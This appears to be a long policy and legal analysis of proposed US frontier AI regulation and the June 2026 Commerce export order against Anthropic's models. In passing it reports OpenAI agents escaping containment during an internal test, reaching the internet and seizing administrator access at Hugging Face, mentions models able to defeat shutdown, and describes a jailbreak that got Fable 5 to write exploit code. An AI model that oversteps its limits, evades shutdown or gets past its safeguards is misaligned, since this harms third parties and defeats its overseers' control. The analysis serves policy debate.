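| FRONTIER Act report, early start | The agents' takeover of the software library | July 8 |
| FRONTIER Act report, late start | OpenAI's first account of the attack | July 23 |
| Extra assessment under the FRONTIER Act | Logs, staff interviews and access to systems | August or later; the bill sets no deadline |
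| Homeland Security subpoena | Alerts, messages and sworn testimony about the June 27 decision | Early August, or months later if OpenAI fought it |
| Board like the NTSB | The same evidence and a public finding on the cause | Preliminary facts in late August; full report in 2027 |

Only the early report could have helped prevent the attack, and only if an official had read it at once, understood it and called OpenAI. A subpoena would have been more useful afterward, for example to find out who decided on June 27 that the test could continue and what they knew. With one, the government might have obtained this evidence about three weeks before the public learned of the early warnings.

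The government could also have combined the two companies' information. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An office that had received OpenAI's report on July 8 and one from Hugging Face on July 16 might have found the connection before either company did. But both reports would have had to reach the same people, and Hugging Face might well have gone to CISA or the FBI, while OpenAI would have reported to Commerce.

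Congress could get earlier warnings by adding near misses to the reporting duty. Pilots, for example, can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration usually waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days. AI developers would be more willing to report near misses if they had similar protection, but it should not cover a company that repeatedly ignored the same problem.

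A clear technical trigger for reporting would also help. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, has sought to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). If those rules required a report whenever a model reached the internet without permission, OpenAI's 72 hours could have started around May 26, giving the government about six weeks' warning. The government would also have received many reports of harmless events, so it would need enough staff to sort them.

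Another House bill would go further by requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Such a duty could apply before any incident had occurred.

### Employees who report or testify

An employee may be the only person willing to tell the government that a company's report is incomplete. Under the FRONTIER Act, employees could use the channel for public reports of critical safety incidents, so ARI's objection that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations is slightly too strong. But they would have no dedicated channel for reporting other violations, such as misleading an auditor, and the bill would not stop the company from firing them for reporting.

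The sponsors' earlier draft did better because, as DLA Piper noted, it barred retaliation against whistleblowers. The California, New York and Illinois laws also protect whistleblowers, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The FRONTIER Act might leave those protections in place, since its preemption clause doesn't mention retaliation. But a company could argue that a rule protecting people who report safety incidents is part of incident reporting, which the clause does cover. Congress could prevent that dispute by adding a sentence to the Act.

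Other federal laws give employees partial protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets them disclose a trade secret confidentially to a government official to report a suspected violation of law, so it may not help someone who reports a dangerous but legal model. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report suspected securities fraud, but poor safety testing is not always fraud.

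A subpoena can protect a witness, because a confidentiality agreement normally can't excuse someone from giving testimony that the law requires. Investigators therefore sometimes subpoena people who are already willing to talk. The company may still look for another reason to dismiss the witness, so a good statute would ban retaliation against anyone who testifies or reports a danger in good faith, give that person a quick way to get the job back, and void contracts that forbid such reports.

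### First Amendment objections

A company may argue that a duty to report forces it to speak against its will. Courts review some disclosure requirements for businesses leniently under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which concerned a lawyer's advertisement. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the lawyer to add "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of his services, because the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

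The Court limited the *Zauderer* rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was not about the centers' own services and its subject was controversial. It held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment.

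*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to AI regulation. California required large social media companies to tell the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism, and how they handled such posts. The federal appeals court for the western states held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. Because the law made companies express views on disputed political questions, it had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling reason and to restrict speech no more than necessary.

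A developer could use *X Corp.* to challenge the FRONTIER Act's requirement that it publish reports containing the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments. It might argue that any judgment about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is a disputed opinion. The government would answer that the developer has already done the tests and only has to disclose the results. The government would also have a stronger reason than California had in that case, since preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest.

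Incident-reporting requirements should be easier to defend. "Agents gained administrator access on June 26" is a factual statement about the company's own system, and the report would go confidentially to an official who could act on it. Courts have upheld similar reporting duties for decades. The requirement would be harder to defend if the company also had to say whether its model was too dangerous to release.

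The First Amendment gives companies even less protection against a subpoena for existing records, because they don't have to write anything new. Congress could therefore limit compulsory incident reports to dates, events and measurements, and let investigators subpoena records of the company's internal opinions when they have a reason to need them.

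## Licensing developers and approving models

A licensing rule makes an activity, such as building or releasing a model, illegal until an official approves it, so a developer must wait if the government doesn't respond. Audits, subpoenas and incident reports, by contrast, let a developer build and release a model without prior approval. The Sanders–Casar bill would require licenses for frontier AI. Since June 2026, the Commerce Department has run a voluntary review that gives officials some of the influence they would have under licensing.

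### The developer, the model and the auditor

A developer license allows a company to work on frontier models after officials check its security, staff and past conduct. The license lasts until officials suspend or revoke it. Model approval covers a single model, usually just before release, and depends on tests of what that model can do. A government can also license only the auditors, as the FRONTIER Act would with its independent verification organizations, and let developers release models without permission.

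Developer licenses and model approvals address different risks. A careful company can still train a dangerous model, and a company with poor security can get approval for a model that seems harmless and later have a more powerful one stolen.

Under the 2024 bill in the U.S. Senate, the government would have reviewed models before a developer deployed them. The bill defined deployment as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer", which included open-source release but not internal use. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so such a review would have come too late to prevent the attack. A developer license could have required OpenAI to contain its models from the start.

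### The Sanders–Casar procedure

Sanders had already called for approval before release in a bill on data centers. According to Gizmodo, that bill's moratorium on data centers would have lasted until Congress passed laws requiring, among other things, government approval of AI systems before their release. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which now has the House number H.R. 10538, would set up the approval system itself. It uses both a developer license and model approval:

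1. Work on advanced AI stops as soon as the bill becomes law. The pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.
2. The pause ends when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.
3. Any company that wants to build or sell advanced AI must then get a charter from the department.
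4. Before it develops a model, the company submits a plan.
5. During development, the department monitors the model for dangerous capabilities and supervises the removal of some of them, such as the ability to defeat a shutdown command.
6. The company gets the department's final approval before it releases the model to the public. The monitoring continues after release.

The company would have to give the department complete access to its computer systems and buildings, including data centers (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison or a ten-year ban from working in the industry. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death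 penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

It is hard to determine when the pause would end, because few federal departments ever fill every post. A court might have to decide when this one was fully staffed. A president could prolong the pause by leaving jobs empty, or end it early by calling a skeleton staff complete.

The computing threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, so it covers much smaller companies. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and one of 10^26 costs about $140 million. The Secretary could adjust the threshold as the technology advanced, so this problem would be easy to fix.

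Combining the approval system with a permanent ban on superintelligence creates a harder problem. The bill defines superintelligence partly as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The department could never approve such a system and would supervise the destruction of any that existed. An applicant whose tests showed too much ability could therefore lose the model, which gives companies a reason to test less thoroughly or to report weak results. The department would have to run its own tests rather than rely on the applicant's.

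The bill's prospects have improved only slightly since September. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Testing is a much weaker requirement than approval. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of the party's agenda, but Wilkins notes that more moderate Democrats may not agree. President Trump could also veto the bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

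Opponents have mostly attacked the ban. Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would hold back medicine and productivity (ITIF, 2026). Someone who accepts that argument could still favor licensing, since an approval system can let useful models through.

### Mandatory testing without approval

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) proposed something between an audit and a license. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938) would require developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different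 definition, but Congress Docket notes that Congress would have to approve it.

The Energy Department would run the tests. It already operates the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has secure buildings and many scientists with clearances. It would have 90 days to start the program. A developer that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day.

However, the bill does not set a standard that models must meet in the tests. A developer that took part and handed over the code, weights and other material the department requested could release its model even if the tests went badly. The department would need some other law to stop the release.

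The sponsors wanted evidence before choosing a permanent system. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight. Under the bill's text on congress.wiki, the program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The Secretary would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

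The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, but it has not become law. The idea has some Republican support beyond Hawley, since a proposal from Sen. Blackburn's office includes an Energy Department program with the same name.

### Commerce's voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It lets developers give the government access to certain models before release for a review of up to 30 days, which focuses on the models' hacking ability and other national-security concerns. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permits. After the 30 days, a developer can legally release the model regardless of what the reviewers found.

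Curi's sources did not name the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models that Commerce had reviewed. Anthropic gave officials a preview of Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards for public use. The administration reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a smaller group of approved organizations, while officials examined security concerns.

In practice, a developer would find it hard to refuse such a request. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce imposed an export license requirement on Anthropic's newest models. HSF Kramer concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a company to stay out of the review. But taking part did not protect Anthropic, which had cooperated in the review.

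The arrangement therefore gives officials much of the power of a licensing agency without the duties that normally come with it. By late June, the government had not published the review's procedures, its standards or its definition of a covered model. A company that delays a model after a phone call from the White House has no decision to appeal, whereas a company that is denied a license can usually get written reasons and appeal.

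| Proposal or order | Models covered | Can officials refuse a release? | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10^25 or more training operations | Yes | The developer must wait |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 training operations | Only if the developer does not take part in testing | A developer that has cooperated can release |
| June 2026 executive order | Criteria still unpublished in late June 2026 | No, but Commerce may use export controls | The developer can release |

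### The argument over licensing

The standard case for licensing dates from 2023, before any of these proposals. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, identified three features of frontier models that make them hard to regulate after release: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to make a deployed model reliably safe, and models can spread quickly once someone publishes or steals them. Fines come too late if the harm is very large or nobody can recall the model.

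They proposed starting with safety standards and a duty to register and report. They thought the government should reserve licensing, a further step, for the riskiest activities, and warned that it could be excessive for the models of 2023. They would have licensed wide deployment first, but saw good reasons to license development too, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies use models internally. The events of 2026 strengthen both parts of this argument. Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous to release to the public, and OpenAI's accident happened before any release.

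Neel Guha and colleagues argue against licensing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), which examines whether the government could carry out several popular proposals. Their first objection is that agencies lack the expertise. A licensing office must judge every application, while a regulator that oversees auditors can check a sample of their audits, so licensing needs more specialists than the government has ever employed in this field. Outside evaluators would help, but an official would still have to understand their reports well enough to refuse a powerful company a license.

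They also object that there are no agreed standards. Examiners can apply a driving test in the same way to everyone, but words like "safe" and "trustworthy" don't specify how many dangerous answers in a thousand are too many, or how much weight to give a model's medical benefits. Vague standards make decisions unpredictable and leave room for favoritism. This is their most serious objection, because more money would not solve it. An office could reduce the problem by starting with a few measurable conditions, such as whether outsiders can steal the weights, and adding others as testing improves.

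Their third concern is that licensing protects established companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable AI, and critics suspected that he wanted to keep competitors out. How serious this concern is depends heavily on the threshold. An application that cost $20 million would add 2 percent to the cost of a $1 billion project but more than double the cost of a $14 million one. Most applicants could afford it at the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but many could not at the Sanders–Casar threshold.

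The case for licensing is strongest when the license covers a company's security and containment, because the standards there are fairly clear and failure can't be undone. The objections are more convincing when officials must approve each model, since that requires a judgment that even specialists dispute.

### Who has to prove what, and what delay costs

American drug law shows why it matters what happens when a regulator doesn't respond to an application. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 the agency gave Frances Kelsey, a newly hired reviewer, an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She thought the safety evidence was weak and repeatedly asked for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end of 1961, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth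 defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide but only a few in the United States.

Kelsey's persistence kept thalidomide off the American market even though the law favored the applicant. Congress changed the law in 1962, and a company now has to show that its drug is safe and effective and get FDA approval before selling it. The company had also given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for trial use while its application was pending, and Congress tightened the rules for trials too. An AI law would need similar rules for limited releases, since a developer could otherwise release a model to thousands of people without approval by calling them testers.

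When drug regulators are cautious, patients wait longer for treatment. The FDA currently aims to decide on an ordinary new drug within ten months of accepting the application, or within six if the drug promises a major improvement. People who die waiting for a good drug are harder to identify than people injured by a bad one, so officials have a reason to be too cautious. A reviewer of AI models would face the same pressure. Keeping a model like Mythos from everyone would delay repairs as well as attacks.

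Drug regulators deal with this partly by letting a few patients take a drug before it is widely available. Anthropic did something similar by giving the government and a few dozen security vendors and technology companies access to Mythos. A license could also expand access in stages, as long as no serious problem appeared.

Nuclear licensing is slower, and it shows the risk of requiring two approvals for one project. Under the traditional procedure, a company needed one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, because state and county officials refused to take part in evacuation planning while the finished plant waited for its second license. The Sanders–Casar procedure has the same structure. A company files a plan with the department before development and needs approval at the end, so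 it could spend a billion dollars training a model under its plan and then fail to get permission to release it.

In 1989, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission created an alternative that lets it issue a combined license before construction. The license lists the inspections and tests that the finished reactor must pass, and the commission can't easily add new ones once the reactor is built. An AI department could similarly set the tests for a model when it accepted the development plan, although it would need an exception for unforeseen dangers.

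Even so, nuclear reviews take years. NuScale, an American reactor company, applied for certification of a small reactor design at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023, after spending more than $500 million. In May 2025 Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. A reactor's owner can spread the cost of delay over an operating life that may last 60 years. A frontier developer has only months to recover that cost, so an AI licensing law would need a deadline of weeks.

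### Licensing as a prior restraint on speech

A developer that was denied a license would probably argue that the licensing law is a prior restraint and violates the First Amendment. A prior restraint bars people from speaking without the government's permission, instead of punishing them afterward for unlawful speech. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional.

The leading case on licensing is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state's censors, who would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because Maryland's system gave film exhibitors too little protection. Under the Court's ruling, a censorship system needs three safeguards:

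- The censor must go to court to stop the film and must prove that the Constitution does not protect it.
- Any restraint before the court rules must last only for a short, fixed period.
- The court must decide promptly.

The Sanders–Casar bill would have trouble meeting this test. It would require the developer, rather than the department, to justify the model, and Sanders and Casar's summary gives the department no deadline. The opening pause would be even harder to defend because it has no fixed end and applies to every developer, whatever its model does.

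The government would answer that *Freedman* doesn't apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring a permit for park events with more than 50 people. The rule didn't depend on what anyone said, so the city needed only clear standards and a way to challenge a refusal in court. An AI license might qualify for this easier test if it concerned what a model does, such as breaking into computers, rather than the ideas it expresses.

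Courts have considered this distinction for computer code. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government treated it as an export that needed a license. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeals judges held that the source code was speech because programmers use it to explain ideas. They found the licensing rules unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadlines. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide again. The opinion is therefore not binding precedent, though its argument is still persuasive.

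*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law in four Midwestern and Southern states. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may regulate what the code makes a computer do if the rule serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met this standard.

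### Published weights and hosted models

The Supreme Court has not decided whether model weights are speech. A developer that publishes them can argue that researchers study and modify weights much as Bernstein's colleagues studied his program. The government can reply that weights, unlike source code, are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation, and that they matter mainly because a computer can run them. Judges who accept that reply may treat weights more like a machine than a document.

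The government's practical case is also strongest for published weights, because it cannot recall them. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, because wrongly allowing publication could have contributed to nuclear war. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. A judge might accept the same reasoning for weights that would help an amateur make a biological weapon, but would want more evidence about that particular model than that it had crossed a threshold of 10^25 operations.

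A hosted model raises different issues because the weights stay on the developer's computers and users see only the model's answers. The developer can argue that the answers are its speech, or that users have a right to receive them. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that a chatbot's output was speech. Other judges may disagree, especially when a company has trained its model to express certain values.

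How strictly courts would review a license would therefore depend on its conditions. A rule that the model must not discuss certain subjects regulates content, so it would face much stricter review than a rule that regulates conduct, such as a requirement that the company be able to shut down a hosted model or that it keep the model from reaching outside computers. Many AI safety rules regulate both. For example, an official who tested whether a model gave out instructions for making a toxin would be judging its words because of what someone could do with them.

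The voluntary review could also face a First Amendment challenge. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. It couldn't ban books, but the Supreme Court treated the notices as censorship because distributors didn't feel free to ignore them. A developer could make the same argument if officials mentioned export controls while asking it to delay a model. It would first have to show that releasing the model was speech. Few developers would also want to sue the officials who will review their next model.

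Congress could reduce the constitutional risk by adopting a system similar to the 1938 drug law. A developer would give the department its model and test results, and could release the model after 30 or 60 days unless the department persuaded a judge to stop it. The department would then have the burden of proof and a deadline, as *Freedman* requires. The drawback is that an understaffed office could miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through, and it might not have a reviewer who keeps asking for more evidence, as Frances Kelsey did.

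## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

The United States has no licensing law for AI, but on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to require a license for two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic shut both models down that evening, and the public could not use either for the next 18 days.

### From release to shutdown

The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are versions of the same underlying system. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. It made the classifiers block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got past them would usually get help only with routine security work.

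The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. A person close to Anthropic said the government had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

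The two sides give different accounts of what happened next. Former AI czar David Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. The statement did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic acknowledged on June 30.

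Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Until further notice, Anthropic would need a license to export either model or give any foreign national access to it, anywhere in the world. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a copy seen by Bloomberg (News Times, 2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

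Under the order, American citizens and permanent residents could keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people open an account with an email address and a form that does not ask their nationality. A customer's internet address gives a rough location, but users can easily disguise it. Even an accurate location would not establish nationality, since a foreign engineer may work in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone.

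### Eighteen days of talks

That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On Monday, Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined them. The two sides talked almost every day.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This was sensible because officials knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

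Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with U.S. interests, according to Fortune (2026). His letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

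Anthropic gave more detail in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more ordinary coding requests. The company also made four undertakings:

- to give designated government partners earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to let them test the safeguards
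- to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- to work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

The outcome resembles a CFIUS mitigation agreement, but without the deadlines or the protection against a second review. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of those commitments have not been disclosed, so outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic has kept them.

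### The two legal grounds

The letter cited two powers, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The broader one is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

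Section 4817 helps the government because it says Commerce can impose an interim control by informing a person that a license is required. But the power covers technologies that several agencies have identified together through a process that includes public comment. On June 18 four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required interagency and public notice process and, if not, what allowed it to skip that step. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked who in the administration would decide whether to restore access.

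The other power is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which Commerce issues under export law. It applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce can then notify an individual company, through an "is informed" letter, that it needs a license for specified exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a general rule or public comment, and the letter is usually confidential.

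Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those letters usually concern particular customers, but the June letter cut off access for every foreign national, from a nurse in Australia to a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but says that using this ground for a worldwide ban is unprecedented.

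Commerce could defend the ban's breadth by arguing that a ban limited to a few countries would fail, because a Russian officer can easily open an account that appears to be in Australia. But the order did nothing to stop the same officer from paying an American to type in the questions and forward the answers.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both powers apply only to exports, reexports and transfers of items that export law covers. When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer goes abroad. The order's validity therefore depends on whether letting that person use the model counts as an export.

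Under export law's "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein separates three things Commerce might be trying to control: the model's weights, its dangerous answers, and all use of the model.

The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. It could even exclude researchers the company needed to fix the safeguards.

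Commerce has a reasonable argument for blocking dangerous answers. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 wrote attack code for a foreign user, the code might qualify as technology, and the user would have received it. But the argument does not cover a recipe or a summary of a novel. To justify blocking every answer, Commerce would have to show that the safeguards could not reliably separate the dangerous ones from the rest, which Anthropic disputes.

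*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a post on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that the letter restricted the models rather than particular answers, and did not specify which controlled items those answers might help someone develop or use.

Commerce would probably defend a ban on all use by pointing to distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. A competitor can copy part of a model's ability this way without seeing the weights, so Commerce could argue that access amounts to release.

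The Harvard Law Review post responds with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but excludes object code, which computers run. The exclusion applies even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from the object code. Commerce also said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The comparison is strong but not conclusive, because Commerce could reply that distillation is easier to automate than reverse engineering.

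Commerce's past statements are a bigger problem for the government. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the user did not receive the software or its source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Critics infer from the bill that Commerce lacks this power today. The inference is reasonable, but legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt about existing law, and one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot determine what the 2018 law means.

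Commerce could probably control the models' weights and might be able to control some of their answers, but its case for banning all use by foreigners was weak. Commerce also had better-suited options. Mayer Brown suggests publishing a temporary control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which models it covered. The president could also try emergency sanctions law, which the Treasury has used to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but that law exempts "informational materials", which might well include a model's answers.

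Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's summary of the complaint in *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

Such a challenge is difficult because the 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. A company can argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it cannot win just by showing that Commerce gave poor reasons. Lutnick also withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which gave the government grounds to argue that the judge had nothing left to decide.

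### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in court with another department when the June letter arrived. The Defense Department had wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic had refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defense contracts over dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

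Anthropic did not agree. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The Pentagon relied on two statutes that Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, and the results conflict.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27 in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. She also found that they had violated the Fifth Amendment by penalizing it without first giving it due process, and that they hadn't shown the matter was urgent. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, and the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after calling it a threat.

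On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

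Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it for defense work.

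This history led some observers to suspect that the June order was another punishment, and Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by publicly celebrating it. But the order came from Commerce, not Hegseth's department. Commerce issued it after a specific report from a company that had invested in Anthropic, and lifted it once Anthropic had made changes. The public evidence does not show that Commerce was retaliating, but Commerce could not easily disprove it because it had published no criteria for its decision.

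### How Commerce used its power

The order worked faster than any court or rulemaking process could have. If Fable 5 had been helping attackers break into hospitals that Friday, shutting it down within hours could have prevented serious harm. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute makes the process fair, clear and transparent.

Commerce had no deadline for reconsidering its decision. For the first two weeks, the partners who had been using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws also lost access to it. Commerce could have exempted them in its first letter, since it listed trusted partners two weeks later.

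Commerce also had no published test for how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four things: how much ability the user gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy the technique is to obtain. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first, because in Anthropic's tests several less capable models found the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Those models included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, so Chinese intelligence officers could have obtained the exploit code without Fable 5.

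Those tests are the company's own and don't settle the matter. Officials may have feared that a small gap in the safeguards would lead attackers to a larger one, and the model behind Fable 5's safeguards was much stronger than competing models. That would have been a reasonable basis for the order, but it does not appear in the reported accounts of Lutnick's letter. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

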